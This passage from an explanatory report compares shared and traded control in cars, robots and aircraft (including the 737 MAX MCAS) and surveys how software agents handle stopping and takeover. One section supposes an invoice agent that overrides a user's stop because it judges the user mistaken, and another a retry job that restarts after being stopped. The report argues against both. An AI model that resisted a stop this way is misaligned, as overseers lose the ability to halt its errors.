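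## Should person and machine act at the same time or take turns?

Most of the takeovers described so far were a form of *traded control*, in which the automation stops controlling a function when the person takes it over. In *shared control*, both act on the same function at once. At Nagoya, the crew and the autopilot pushed the plane's nose in opposite directions for about half a minute, which led to the crash. That conflict was unplanned, but some engineers share control on purpose because they think it avoids much of the confusion of switching.

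Both terms apply to one function at a time, such as steering. A driver and a car share control of steering when both turn the wheel. If the driver steers while cruise control holds the speed, they aren't sharing control, because each has a separate job.

### Sharing a steering wheel

*Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) describes how a driver and automation can share control through touch. While the driver holds the steering wheel, a motor pulls it like a spring towards the angle the automation has calculated. The position of the wheel still steers the car. The driver can follow the pull or, if they disagree, push harder against the resistance they feel. As long as the motor is weaker than the driver's arms, the driver can always override the automation without it having to switch off first.

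Designers have to choose how stiff to make the spring. A stiffer spring keeps the car more accurately in its lane but is harder for the driver to overpower. Abbink and colleagues found that researchers had mostly chosen the stiffness by trial and error.

The results depend on whether the driver and the automation are aiming for the same place. In 2005, Griffiths and Gillespie found that this kind of guidance improved lane following by at least 30 per cent and reduced the demand on drivers' eyes by about 29 per cent. But when drivers had to avoid objects in the lane, they hit more of them with the guidance than without it, as the motor was still pulling the car back to the middle of the lane.

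The guidance could switch off whenever the driver uses the indicator, but drivers sometimes forget to indicate. Abbink, Mulder and other colleagues worked on an alternative in which a firm enough push on the wheel makes the guidance aim for the next lane. To the driver, this feels like pushing the car over a small hill, and indicating makes the hill less steep. In their experiment, drivers changed lanes with little effort and still got the benefits of lane keeping. This kind of override gives the automation a new target without switching it off.

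### Blending two commands

Sharing can also happen entirely in software. The computer takes the person's command and the automation's command and calculates a weighted average:

u = (1 − α)u_H + αu_A

Here u_H is the person's input, u_A is the automation's, and α is the automation's weight, from 0 to 1. Suppose a driver turns the wheel 10 degrees and the automation's command is 2 degrees. If α is 0.25, the car steers 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 degrees. If α is 0.75, it steers 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 degrees.

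A simple model of the shared steering wheel gives the same answers. Suppose the driver's arms act like a spring centred on 10 degrees and the motor acts like one centred on 2. The wheel settles where the two forces balance, which is at 8 degrees if the arms are three times as stiff as the motor, and at 4 if the motor is three times as stiff as the arms. The automation's weight is the motor's share of the total stiffness.

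With a shared wheel, drivers can therefore reduce α by tensing their arms, as people naturally do when resisting a force. They can also feel when the automation is steering differently. If software does the averaging, the driver's wheel stays at 10 degrees while the car steers at 8, and the driver may not know why. Abbink and colleagues warn that this makes it hard for people to tell when and how to disagree with the automation.

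Averaging two good commands can also produce a bad one. If a box falls onto the road, the driver might steer 10 degrees left while the automation steers 10 degrees right. The equally weighted average is zero, so the car goes straight into the box.

Della Penna and colleagues tested a way round this in a driving simulator in 2010. When an object appeared ahead, the motor made the wheel easier to turn away from the collision course in either direction. The driver alone chose left or right, and the motor then helped to steer that way. Drivers crashed less often than they did without help and responded at least a tenth of a second sooner.

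### When a robot guesses the goal

People often find it slow and awkward to operate a robot arm remotely, so engineers have the robot help. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) treats this help as blending the person's input with the robot's prediction of what the person is trying to do, and shows that several existing methods fit the same description. A parameter, α, determines how much the prediction counts. *Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) proposes that α should depend on how good the prediction is.

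Their robot predicts the goal by comparing the person's movements with an efficient path to each object. Suppose a cup and a bottle are each 60 centimetres from the robot's hand. The person moves the hand 20 centimetres, which leaves it 42 centimetres from the cup and 50 from the bottle. This is a detour of 2 centimetres (20 + 42 − 60) if the person is heading to the cup, and 10 if they are heading to the bottle.

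A larger detour makes a goal less likely. If every 10 centimetres of detour divides a goal's likelihood by about 2.7, and both goals were equally likely at first, the robot should now put the chance that the cup is the goal at 69 per cent. That might justify a little help, but not taking over the whole movement. If no object fits the person's movements, α can drop to zero, leaving the person in full control.

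Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013), in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, tested what happens when the robot guesses wrong. Eight students used their own body movements to make a robot grasp one of two objects on a table. The help came in two forms:

- *Timid* help increased with the robot's confidence but never took full control.
- *Aggressive* help took full control once confidence passed a threshold.

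In half of the trials, the researchers told the robot which object the student wanted. In the other half, the robot headed for the nearer object, which was always the wrong one, until the student had clearly moved towards the other.

A wrong guess added an average of 30.1 seconds to a task that averaged about 28 seconds across all trials. Students were slower overall with aggressive help, but the robot was wrong far more often than a useful robot would be. Dragan and colleagues estimate that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot guessed wrong less than 16 per cent of the time. At that break-even point, 84 right guesses save as much time as 16 wrong ones add, so each wrong guess must add about five times as much time as a right one saves.

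The 16 per cent is a rough estimate because the study had only eight students. The figure also covers only speed. When the task was easy and the robot guessed right, half the students preferred timid help. Some of them accepted being slightly slower because they felt more in control.

Other students followed the robot's movements during aggressive help without realising that they were no longer controlling it. Their movements matched the robot's so closely that they felt no conflict. Shared control can therefore cause mode confusion too, and people may find out who is in control only when they try to move differently from the machine.

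People can learn to make their goals more obvious. After training, four other users exaggerated their movements to the left or right to show which object they wanted. The robot's predictions improved only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1, partly because its arm didn't move like theirs. Another four users raised the score from 0.21 to 0.42 with a simulated arm that moved like their own.

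### Do drivers steer more if the car allows it?

Some cars on sale already share the steering with the driver to a limited extent. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) call steering *cooperative* if the car keeps helping while the driver steers within the lane. Mueller, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, and her colleagues surveyed 1,260 people who owned and regularly used partially automated cars.

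The Ford and Nissan systems in the survey were cooperative. The Tesla and General Motors (GM) systems switched off their steering when the driver steered, though GM's could come back on once the driver had returned to the middle of the lane.

Owners watched three videos, filmed from a car like their own with the automation on. In the first, the road was empty. In the second, the car overtook a pickup truck and trailer that were touching the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer swerved in and out of their lane before the car passed. After each video, owners said what they would do with their hands and whether they would steer.

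| Would have no hands on the wheel | Ford | Nissan | GM | Tesla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty road | 11% | 4% | 9% | 7% |
| Truck close to the line | 7% | 4% | 10% | 8% |
| Swerving truck | 7% | 3% | 11% | 9% |

After adjusting for how often people normally drove hands-free, Mueller and colleagues found that owners of cooperative systems were 40 per cent less likely to keep their hands off the wheel beside the truck on the line, and 48 per cent less likely with the swerving truck. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at 9 to 61 per cent and 22 to 67 per cent respectively. The difference on the empty road was not significant.

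The absolute differences behind these percentages are small, because few owners in any group would have kept their hands off the wheel. For the swerving truck, about 10 per cent of GM and Tesla owners would have done so, compared with 5 per cent of Ford and Nissan owners. Owners of cooperative systems were also 26 to 36 per cent more likely, depending on the video, to say they would steer to one side of the lane.

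The answers are stated intentions, which can be quite different from what people do on the road. The owners also chose their cars, and people who like to steer may prefer a Nissan. Nissan owners were the least likely to take their hands off the wheel even on the empty road. The survey can't separate the effect of the steering system from the effect of who buys it.

In IIHS's press release about the survey, *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller suggests that drivers may avoid steering if they have to keep switching the system back on. This is plausible, but most owners of all four makes thought their system stayed on while they steered, and only a small minority in each group thought it switched off completely, as Tesla's did. If the design affects what drivers do, it probably does so through habit, since so few GM and Tesla owners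 knew what their own system did.

Here too, drivers misjudge what remains automated after an override. Most of them already believe that steering works cooperatively, which is a better argument for cooperative steering than the differences in stated intentions.

### The case for each side

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents a debate that the three had been holding in front of students for about ten years. Abbink argues for haptic shared control in any car whose driver is still responsible for safety. De Winter argues for traded control, and Petermeijer looks for common ground.

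Abbink mainly argues that drivers who keep their hands on the wheel can feel what the automation is doing and correct it at once. His most striking evidence is a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who were sharing the steering stayed on the road, but all those who had left it to the automation went off the road.

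De Winter replies that such failures are very rare, and that sharing brings only small benefits the rest of the time. In one experiment on a narrow road, drivers averaged 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane without help and 7.4 with it. They also drove faster with the help, at 113 kilometres an hour instead of 106, which could cancel any gain in safety.

De Winter also argues that sharing control lets drivers interfere when the automation is right. Bhardwaj and colleagues (2020) used a simulator to test automation that steered around a pedestrian. In some trials, they deliberately made it steer into oncoming traffic. De Winter used their results to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99 per cent of them and into traffic in the rest.

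| Who steers | Expected collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
| --- | --- |
| The automation alone | 10 |
| Both, with strong guidance | 55 |
| Both, with weak guidance | 228 |

On its own, the automation crashes only in the ten emergencies where it fails. Drivers who share the steering can prevent some of those crashes, but they cause many more by not steering well enough when the automation is right. De Winter adds that the automation alone would have fewer crashes than shared steering even if it failed in a quarter of emergencies.

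Abbink doesn't think emergency systems belong in this debate, because they act only at the last moment and do what people can't. De Winter accuses him of excluding the best counterexample. But even if de Winter is right about emergencies, his result doesn't show who should steer on an ordinary road, where drivers have more time and are better at steering.

The two experiments also make opposite assumptions about how often the automation fails. It always failed in the comparison that Abbink cites, and almost never fails in de Winter's calculation. After an override, the failure rate is probably somewhere in between, because people are more likely to step in when something is wrong. If drivers resisted the automation in all ten emergencies where it is wrong, and in 5 per cent of the 990 where it is right, they would resist about 60 times. The automation would be wrong in about one in six of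 those cases, compared with one in 100 overall.

De Winter could answer that it would still be right in the other five. But an error is much more likely for the user with the invoices, because that user had already seen a wrong tax rate.

Petermeijer thinks the choice between acting together and taking turns depends on how complex the surroundings are. On a simple road, the car can detect its limits early and give the driver plenty of time to take over, so taking turns works well. In moderately complex traffic, the automation may fail without notice, and a driver who is already steering alongside it can correct it at once. In the most complex traffic, such as a crowded city centre, he expects the driver to need full control.

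This is a hypothesis, and de Winter and colleagues say that few studies have compared the two arrangements directly. Petermeijer and others compared them on a test track, using the same automation for both, which steered the car uncomfortably close to a parked car. With traded control, drivers took over and the automation switched off. With shared control, they corrected the steering but had to push against the motor. Drivers preferred shared control, although Petermeijer expects both arrangements to annoy people.

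### Nobody can half-send an email

Steering suits blending the person's and machine's inputs because most angles between 2 and 10 degrees are usable. But an invoice is either sent or not, so if the user wants to hold invoice 81 and the agent is about to send it, one of them has to decide.

Blending the user's and the agent's inputs can fail even when both are numbers. If the user enters a tax rate of 20 per cent and the agent enters 10, the average is 15 per cent, which may not be a legal rate for anyone. Deleting a file, accepting a contract and choosing a recipient are also all-or-nothing. As with the driver choosing which way to go round the box, someone has to make the choice before control can be shared.

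Petermeijer's reasoning also supports taking turns for most software work, because an agent can usually wait for the user. Web agents already work this way.

An agent can still use the idea behind α to decide how much to do without asking. Suppose the user changes the tax rate on invoice 81 from 10 to 20 per cent. The remaining invoices might all need the new rate, or this customer might be an exception. Like the robot choosing between the cup and the bottle, the agent has to infer the user's goal from little evidence. If it guesses wrong, it could put the wrong rate on 119 more invoices, whereas asking takes one message. It should therefore be very confident before it applies the change to invoices it is about to send.

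Software also lacks the physical feedback that makes a shared steering wheel useful. A driver feels the motor pull before the car has moved far. An agent's user gets no warning unless the interface shows each action before it happens and the user is looking.

### Designers and an agent on one canvas

Blending fails for single actions, but people and agents can still work at the same time if they can divide the task. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* with professional designers using Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps. An agent built the page step by step on the designer's canvas, so the designer could watch and edit its work in progress.

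In the first study, ten designers often wanted to join in while the agent was working. But the agent only compared the canvas before and after each step, so it couldn't tell its own changes from the designer's. It sometimes undid the designer's edits, and the designers this happened to stopped editing while it worked.

Son and colleagues then built a second agent, CLEO, that tracked who had made each change. It gave priority to the designer's edits and changed its plan only if those edits conflicted with the plan or pointed in a new direction. Twelve other designers used CLEO for two tasks, adding a section to an existing portfolio and designing a start-up's web page from scratch. Two days later, they watched recordings of their sessions and explained what they had been doing.

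The designers worked alongside the agent in 34 per cent of their 255 requests, gave it new instructions mid-task in 27 per cent, and stopped it early in 7 per cent. They watched it without intervening for at least part of the time in 70 per cent, and left it alone while they did something else in 69 per cent. The figures total more than 100 because designers often did several of these things during one request.

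Working alongside the agent could mean quite different things, and each called for a different response.

| What the designer did | What the agent needed to do |
| --- | --- |
| Changed an element to show what they wanted | Adopt the change and follow it in the rest of the work |
| Edited the same element as the agent | Keep the designer's edits and work with them |
| Finished a part the agent hadn't reached yet | Skip that part and continue with the others |
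| Copied some or all of the unfinished work to develop separately | Leave the copy alone and continue with the original |

Only the second row describes both parties doing the same job at once. In the last two, the designer and the agent work at the same time but on separate parts, which is closer to traded control on a small scale.

Designers wanted the agent to adopt their edits when a change was easier to show than to describe, such as the spacing between elements. Some hadn't known what they preferred until they saw the agent's unfinished version. Designers took over part of the work or made a copy when, for example, they wanted to see a result sooner or had a new idea.

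If the agent had misunderstood the task or was doing it badly, designers might make edits, give it instructions or stop it. They tended to stop it if they didn't know how else to intervene or thought it couldn't do the job at all. Designers who were busy with more important work usually left it alone.

The study shows that people will work alongside an agent if it doesn't undo their edits. But nobody took turns with CLEO for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether working at the same time leads to better designs or faster work. The twelve designers were also experts, working on a canvas where they could see most changes immediately and fix mistakes before anyone else saw the page.

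The invoices would suit this arrangement while they are still drafts. The user could correct draft 95 while the agent prepares draft 120, as long as the agent records who changed what. If the user finishes draft 96 by hand, the agent should skip it, and if the user copies the customer list into a spreadsheet, the agent should leave the spreadsheet alone. But only one of them should have authority to send invoices at any moment, because otherwise a customer could get two.

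## Should any protection stay on when the person overrides?

An override can be a mistake. For example, a driver who swerves around a box in the road may not have seen the car in the next lane. Designers therefore sometimes leave a *protective function* on after an override to prevent or limit harm, such as emergency braking in a car or a spending cap on a software agent. But a protective function can also be wrong, and if its sensor registers a shadow as a car, it may keep the driver from avoiding the box.

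Mistakes by both human operators and automated systems have killed people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two American air-defence systems. In 1988, the system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified a climbing Iranian airliner, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. In 2003, the Patriot system misclassified friendly aircraft in two incidents, and three people died.

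### Airbus limits the pilot and Boeing warns

A plane's *flight envelope* is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. The two largest makers of airliners, Airbus and Boeing, disagree about what should happen when a pilot tries to leave it. Airbus uses *hard limits*, which let the pilot manoeuvre freely inside the envelope but have the computers block commands that would damage the plane or make it lose control. Boeing has traditionally used *soft limits*, which warn the pilot but let the pilot override them.

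Suppose a pilot suddenly sees a mountain ahead and pulls back as hard as possible. Hard limits would let the pilot do this without judging how hard is too hard. With soft limits, the pilot could pull beyond the flight envelope, which might clear the mountain or stall the plane.

Kahn and colleagues reproduce an FAA summary of the Airbus and Boeing philosophies. Airbus holds that automation must keep the plane within the normal envelope, and must not work against the pilot there "except when absolutely necessary for safety". Boeing holds that the pilot is the final authority and that automation should help the pilot, not replace them. Hard limits are most useful when the pilot is panicking or disoriented, and soft limits when the computer has bad data or the designers never imagined the situation.

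Accidents have exposed weaknesses in both philosophies. Airbus's automation normally makes stalls rare, but it didn't prevent the stall that led to the 2009 Air France crash, after the autopilot had disconnected. Some critics concluded that so much protection had left pilots dependent on it and short of practice. Kahn and colleagues think either philosophy can work if manufacturers apply it consistently and explain it to pilots. A handful of accidents can't show which is safer, and both companies' planes have good safety records.

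### How the 737 MAX worked against its pilots

Boeing departed from its own tradition with the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

A plane stalls if its *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, gets too high. US rules require the control column to get harder to pull as this angle rises, which discourages the pilot from pulling further. On the MAX, new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) produced this effect by moving the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

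The original MCAS acted on one angle sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in ordinary flight. In its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, describes several ways the pilots could respond.

| What the pilots could do | What it did |
| --- | --- |
| Pull back on the control column | Raised the nose with the elevator, but did not stop MCAS from moving the stabiliser the other way |
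| Press the electric trim switches under their thumbs | Stopped or reversed the stabiliser, but MCAS could start again five seconds later |
| Flip either of two cutout switches | Cut power to the stabiliser's motor, which stopped both MCAS and the thumb switches |
| Turn a wheel by hand | Moved the stabiliser without the motor |

On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled this override while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling. Pilots instinctively pull back when the nose falls, but doing so no longer stopped the automation that was causing the fall.

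The thumb switches still worked, but only briefly. Boeing had assumed pilots would use them to fully rebalance the plane each time. If the pilots stopped short and the sensor still showed a high angle, the next MCAS command started from a worse position.

The Lion Air pilots apparently didn't know that MCAS existed, and they never used the cutout switches (Baker and Gates, 2019, *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit*). After that crash, Boeing told pilots to use the switches if MCAS went wrong. The Ethiopian crew did so but then found that manual trim wasn't working, according to Flight Safety Foundation's report on the preliminary investigation. Both pilots strained to turn the trim wheel (AeroInside, *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*).

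Baker and Gates report that the force of the air on the tail had probably made the wheel too hard to move. The pilots then appear to have switched the power back on. This restored their electric trim but also MCAS, which soon put the plane into a dive. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* notes another problem, that the engines had stayed at takeoff thrust, and says MCAS activated wrongly four times during the six-minute flight.

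### Two functions behind one switch

The previous generation of the 737 also had two cutout switches, one of which could turn off the automatic trim and leave the thumb switches working. On the MAX, either cutout switch turned off both the automatic trim and the thumb switches. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, told Baker and Gates that the older arrangement would have saved the Ethiopian plane, because Boeing could have told pilots to turn off only the automatic trim.

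Boeing replied that its procedure had always been to flip both switches, so the change made the switches match what pilots already did. Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and former airline pilot, also defended simplicity. He argued that someone pulling on the column with 80 to 100 pounds of force is in no state to work out which switch to use and needs "gut-level instinctive things to do".

Moss is right about pilots under stress, but a simple control can still leave the right functions on. Boeing's procedure seems to have been for a motor that is stuck on and keeps moving the stabiliser, so cutting all power makes sense there. With MCAS, the motor worked but was receiving wrong commands. The pilots needed to stop those commands but keep the motor powered so they could reverse the stabiliser movements MCAS had already made.

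A stop button for an agent can have the same flaw. Suppose the invoice agent and the user share one login for the company's email, and pressing stop revokes it. That prevents the retry job from sending more wrong invoices, but it also prevents the user from sending corrections or checking the sent folder. If the agent had its own login, a single button could cut off the agent completely without affecting the user's access.

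US regulators dealt with MCAS mainly by making it weaker. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required new software with these changes:

- MCAS needs readings from both angle sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches off for the rest of the flight, and the cockpit displays show this.
- It can activate only once each time the sensors detect a high angle.
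- It can't move the stabiliser so far that the pilots are unable to control the plane's pitch with the column alone.

The FAA also found that the MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS, so switching MCAS off is a safe response to a fault. Losing some other protective functions is dangerous, so they can't switch off when a fault occurs.

### When may a machine act without consent?

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use probability to argue that a machine should sometimes take control without asking. In one of their two examples, a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up behind. The car's computer could respond in three ways:

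- A *warning* tells the driver to stop.
- *Soft protection* makes the steering wheel stiffer, but the driver can push through.
- *Hard protection* ignores the driver's steering for a while.

The computer has to detect that the driver is changing lanes and recognise that this is dangerous. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that errors in these two judgements are independent, so the chance that hard protection prevents the collision is

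P(hard) = P(detects the lane change) × P(recognises the danger)

The other two responses also depend on the driver giving up:

P(soft) = P(hard) × P(driver gives up when the wheel stiffens)

P(warning) = P(hard) × P(driver gives up when warned)

No probability can be greater than 1, so hard protection always prevents at least as many collisions as the others. But the computer will sometimes see danger in a safe lane change. The chance of this is the same for all three:

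P(wrong intervention) = P(detects the lane change) × P(sees a danger that isn't there)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Out of 10,000 lane changes, 100 are dangerous. The computer detects 90 per cent of lane changes, identifies 90 per cent of dangers, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe lane changes as dangerous. Drivers abandon the lane change 80 per cent of the time when the wheel stiffens and 60 per cent of the time when they get a warning.

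| Response | Dangerous lane changes prevented | Safe lane changes it interferes with | What a driver who is right can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | 49 | 178 | Ignore it |
| Soft protection | 65 | 178 | Push harder |
| Hard protection | 81 | 178 | Nothing until it ends |

Although the computer is fairly accurate, more than two-thirds of its interventions are wrong because dangerous lane changes are so rare. Hard protection prevents 16 more dangerous lane changes than soft protection does, but drivers can no longer override the computer in the 178 safe cases. That may be worthwhile if those drivers only miss an exit, but it may not be if some of them were swerving around a box.

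Inagaki and Sheridan's other example is a driver who fails to brake when the car in front slows sharply. Automatic braking prevents more collisions than a warning, for the same reason as before, though braking when there is no danger could get the car hit from behind. Automatic braking should also produce fewer false alarms, because a warning has to come early enough for the driver to react, whereas the computer can gather more information and brake at the last moment.

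The argument is weaker when errors come in clusters. Across all flights, MCAS rarely reacted to a danger that wasn't there, but once its sensor had failed, it could repeat that mistake until the plane crashed. A low average error rate does little to help someone whose machine is already faulty, and that person's repeated attempts to override a protection may be the first sign of the fault. This favours soft protection, which a person can overcome by persisting.

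In a driving simulator where the computer never made a mistake, Inagaki and two colleagues found that drivers readily accepted automatic braking but didn't fully accept hard protection against changing lanes, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do something they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing something they want to do.

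### Emergency braking after an override

International rules protect emergency braking from other automation more clearly than from the driver. Paragraph 5.2.1 of UN Regulation 171 forbids an active driver-assistance system to deactivate or suppress emergency braking, though the system may suppress emergency steering where other regulations allow. If emergency braking brings the car to a standstill, the assistance system must wait for the driver before resuming speed control.

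Paragraph 5.2.1 doesn't cover what emergency braking should do when the driver overrides the assistance. Tesla warns that a Model 3 won't brake for obstacles while the driver is pressing the accelerator, but this warning comes from the instructions for Autosteer. It isn't clear whether it also applies to automatic emergency braking, which is a separate feature.

There are good reasons to obey the accelerator. The driver may need to get out of another vehicle's way, or the obstacle may not exist. But a driver who only wants to go slightly faster also loses the braking, probably without meaning to. Tesla separates driving assistance from safety features more carefully when it suspends Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings to pay attention. They lose Autosteer for a week but keep all the active safety features.

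### Spending caps, permission checks and malware scanning

Software agents have protective functions too. A spending cap limits how much money the agent can commit, a permission check blocks actions it isn't allowed to take, and a malware scanner looks for dangerous files. These should normally stay on when the user presses stop, because they don't interfere with stopping and may still be needed if a background job is running.

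After a takeover, the same protections may limit the user. Suppose the company allows 100 invoice emails a day, in case an agent gets out of control. The agent has sent 80 wrong invoices, so the user has 80 corrections to send, but the limit blocks the last 60. As with the cutout switches, a measure meant to prevent damage also blocks the repair. A limit that counted only the agent's emails would avoid this.

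Some limits should stay on when a person takes over. If the finance director has capped payments at £5,000, an employee who takes over from the agent shouldn't be able to pay £20,000, because the employee has no authority to override the director.

A wrong intervention usually does less harm in other software than in a car. If a malware scanner wrongly blocks an invoice, the user can ask an administrator to release it and receive it an hour late. A driver swerving around a box has no time to get a wrong intervention reversed. Hard limits are therefore easier to justify for most software, except when they could stop the user from ending ongoing harm.

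### Why protection doesn't justify resisting a stop

Suppose the invoice agent receives the stop command but works out that 120 customers are expecting their invoices today. It concludes that the user has made a mistake and carries on. Inagaki and Sheridan's argument doesn't support this, although it might seem to, since a machine is correcting a human error without consent.

Emergency braking deals with one hazard, and engineers can test in advance how often it brakes unnecessarily. An agent that decides whether to obey a stop has to judge whether the whole task should continue, which is much harder to test. Its judgement is also least reliable when the stop is most needed, because the error that led the user to press the button also affects that judgement. If the agent treats the wrong tax rate as correct, it will find nothing wrong with the invoices and will treat the stop as a mistake.

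A protection that wrongly blocks a payment usually causes a delay, and the user can still stop everything else. But if the agent wrongly ignores a stop, it keeps sending incorrect invoices.

Stopping at once can do harm, for example when an agent is halfway through moving a live database. Designers can deal with this by writing a fixed rule for how to stop, so that the agent doesn't decide whether to stop. The software might finish or undo the current step within ten seconds, show the user that it is doing so, and offer a way to force an immediate halt.

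Even a simple protection can end up resisting the person. MCAS did not assess whether the pilots were right, yet it could undo their corrections every few seconds. The FAA's changes suggest three checks for software: whether a protection acts only once, whether the person can overpower it, and whether it switches off visibly when its data are unreliable. A retry job that restarts whenever the user stops it would fail the first check, even if its designers added the restart to make sure customers got their invoices.

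## How do people interrupt software agents now, and what do the products do?

The invoice agent has a single stop button, but most real agents give people several ways to step in. The main ones appear in the 22 systems that Feng and colleagues examined and in instructions from the agents' makers.

| Control | What the user does | What it would mean for the invoices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | Presses a button or key | The agent's current run ends, though background jobs may not |
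| Pause | Presses a button, then resumes later | The agent waits at invoice 81 |
| Message | Types a correction while the agent works | The correction affects later steps, so invoice 81 may still go out |
| Takeover | Operates the agent's browser or desktop directly | The user fills in and sends invoice 81 |
| Approval prompt | Accepts or rejects an action before it happens | Invoice 81 waits for an answer |
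| Watch mode | Stays and watches while the agent uses a sensitive site | The agent pauses if the user leaves |

When a user types a correction in Claude Code, the running step still finishes. Mistral AI's agent, Work, is similar. According to the company's *Safety and approvals*, a correction sent in the chat changes the steps that follow, while a separate button stops the agent.

A user can take over the whole browser or one part of the task. In Cocoa, a research prototype in Feng and colleagues' sample, a switch beside each step of the plan assigns that step to the agent or the user. This is closer to dividing control function by function than a stop button is, but the user has to know which steps matter.

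OpenAI used watch mode in ChatGPT agent, which it has since withdrawn. The agent paused when the user became inactive, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. Feng and colleagues compare watch mode to requiring Tesla drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, because people can follow either rule without paying attention.

### What continues during a takeover

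When a user takes over the agent's browser to correct invoice 81, the agent may keep taking screenshots. These would help it find out what the user changed but might also capture a password. Products have made opposite choices about whether to keep taking them. The table compares ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's current agent for long tasks, with its withdrawn predecessor and with Bytebot, an agent that operates a whole desktop.

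| During a takeover | ChatGPT Work | ChatGPT agent (withdrawn) | Bytebot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screenshots | OpenAI doesn't specify | Stopped | One for every action the user takes |
| Record of the user's actions | OpenAI doesn't specify | Left out passwords and other sensitive data the user typed | Includes every click, scroll and key press |
| Logins | Stay active until they expire or the user clears them | Stayed active between sessions | Bytebot doesn't specify |
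| Background jobs | OpenAI doesn't specify | OpenAI didn't specify | Bytebot doesn't specify |

The details for ChatGPT Work come from OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, those for its predecessor from OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, and those for the desktop agent from Bytebot's *Takeover Mode*. The gaps matter most for background jobs, because a user who relied on these instructions couldn't tell whether a task like the retry job would keep running.

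Bytebot's detailed record should make handback easier, because the agent can see that the user has already sent invoice 81. But Bytebot warns users not to enter anything they don't want in a screenshot. Users can log in to accounts through a separate desktop view, where Bytebot records nothing.

ChatGPT Work also handles logins separately from the rest of a takeover. When a site needs a password, the user types it into a secure form that sends it straight to the remote browser, and the model never sees it. This reduces the need for the user to take over, and for the agent to stop observing when they do. The user may still have to take over for other obstacles, such as a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes an August 2026 trial in which the writer had to solve one by hand on one site.

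The takeover control can fail. On a Mac, ChatGPT sometimes asked the same writer to take over when the interface was frozen or the login panel hadn't appeared. In Bytebot, a task stays stuck in takeover mode if the user leaves the task page without releasing control. A user who thinks the agent has resumed may not notice the problem for hours.

### Leaving is not the same as stopping

People often end a task on a computer by closing the program or the laptop, but this doesn't stop an agent that runs on another computer. ChatGPT Work's browser runs on OpenAI's computers and can continue after the user turns off their phone or computer, though it pauses when it needs information, a login or a confirmation. Similarly, an unfinished task can continue in text after the user ends a voice call, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

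Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, behaves differently. Its sessions run in the cloud, but its built-in browser works only while the desktop app is open and online, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*. Closing the app therefore takes away the agent's browser but may not stop the rest of its work. Someone who uses both products could easily expect them to behave the same way.

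Scheduled work can also outlast the conversation that started it. Closing the laptop, for example, only postponed a scheduled task in Cowork. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted in February that Cowork skipped a task if the computer was asleep and ran it once the computer woke up.

Users can pause or delete ChatGPT's scheduled tasks in a dedicated panel, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. In an older forum thread, *Can't stop task on ChatGPT 4o with scheduled Tasks*, one user said a daily share-price update kept arriving even though they had asked ChatGPT for weeks to cancel it, and a few others reported the same problem. These are only anecdotes, but they show why a user might need to know which control governs a background job.

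### Twenty people and 400 web tasks

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded how people step in when they have several controls. Twenty people each did 20 tasks with CowPilot, a browser extension that ran an agent built on GPT-4o. Ten tasks, such as finding the trade-in value of a video game, were the same for everyone, and participants chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and users could let it continue, pause it or take over.

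The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, covers 400 tasks. Guo and colleagues count 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 (35 per cent) by people. But the paper's averages per task imply only about 500 human steps, or 16 per cent, so it isn't clear how much of the work people did.

People gave three main kinds of reason for stepping in:

- **The agent had made a mistake or got stuck.** It might click the wrong item or repeat the same useless action.
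- **The agent wasn't doing what they wanted.** Sometimes it ignored an instruction, such as a price limit. Sometimes the user hadn't given one, and thought about which brand of toothpaste they preferred only after seeing the agent choose.
- **The website was too hard for the agent, or the risk was too high.** People helped with menus and CAPTCHAs, or stopped the agent before it could do something they couldn't undo.

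Dividing all the work in advance is hard, as the toothpaste example shows, because a user may not know that they want to make a decision until the agent has started making it.

Guo and colleagues also measured whether people gave control back. Their *handback rate* is

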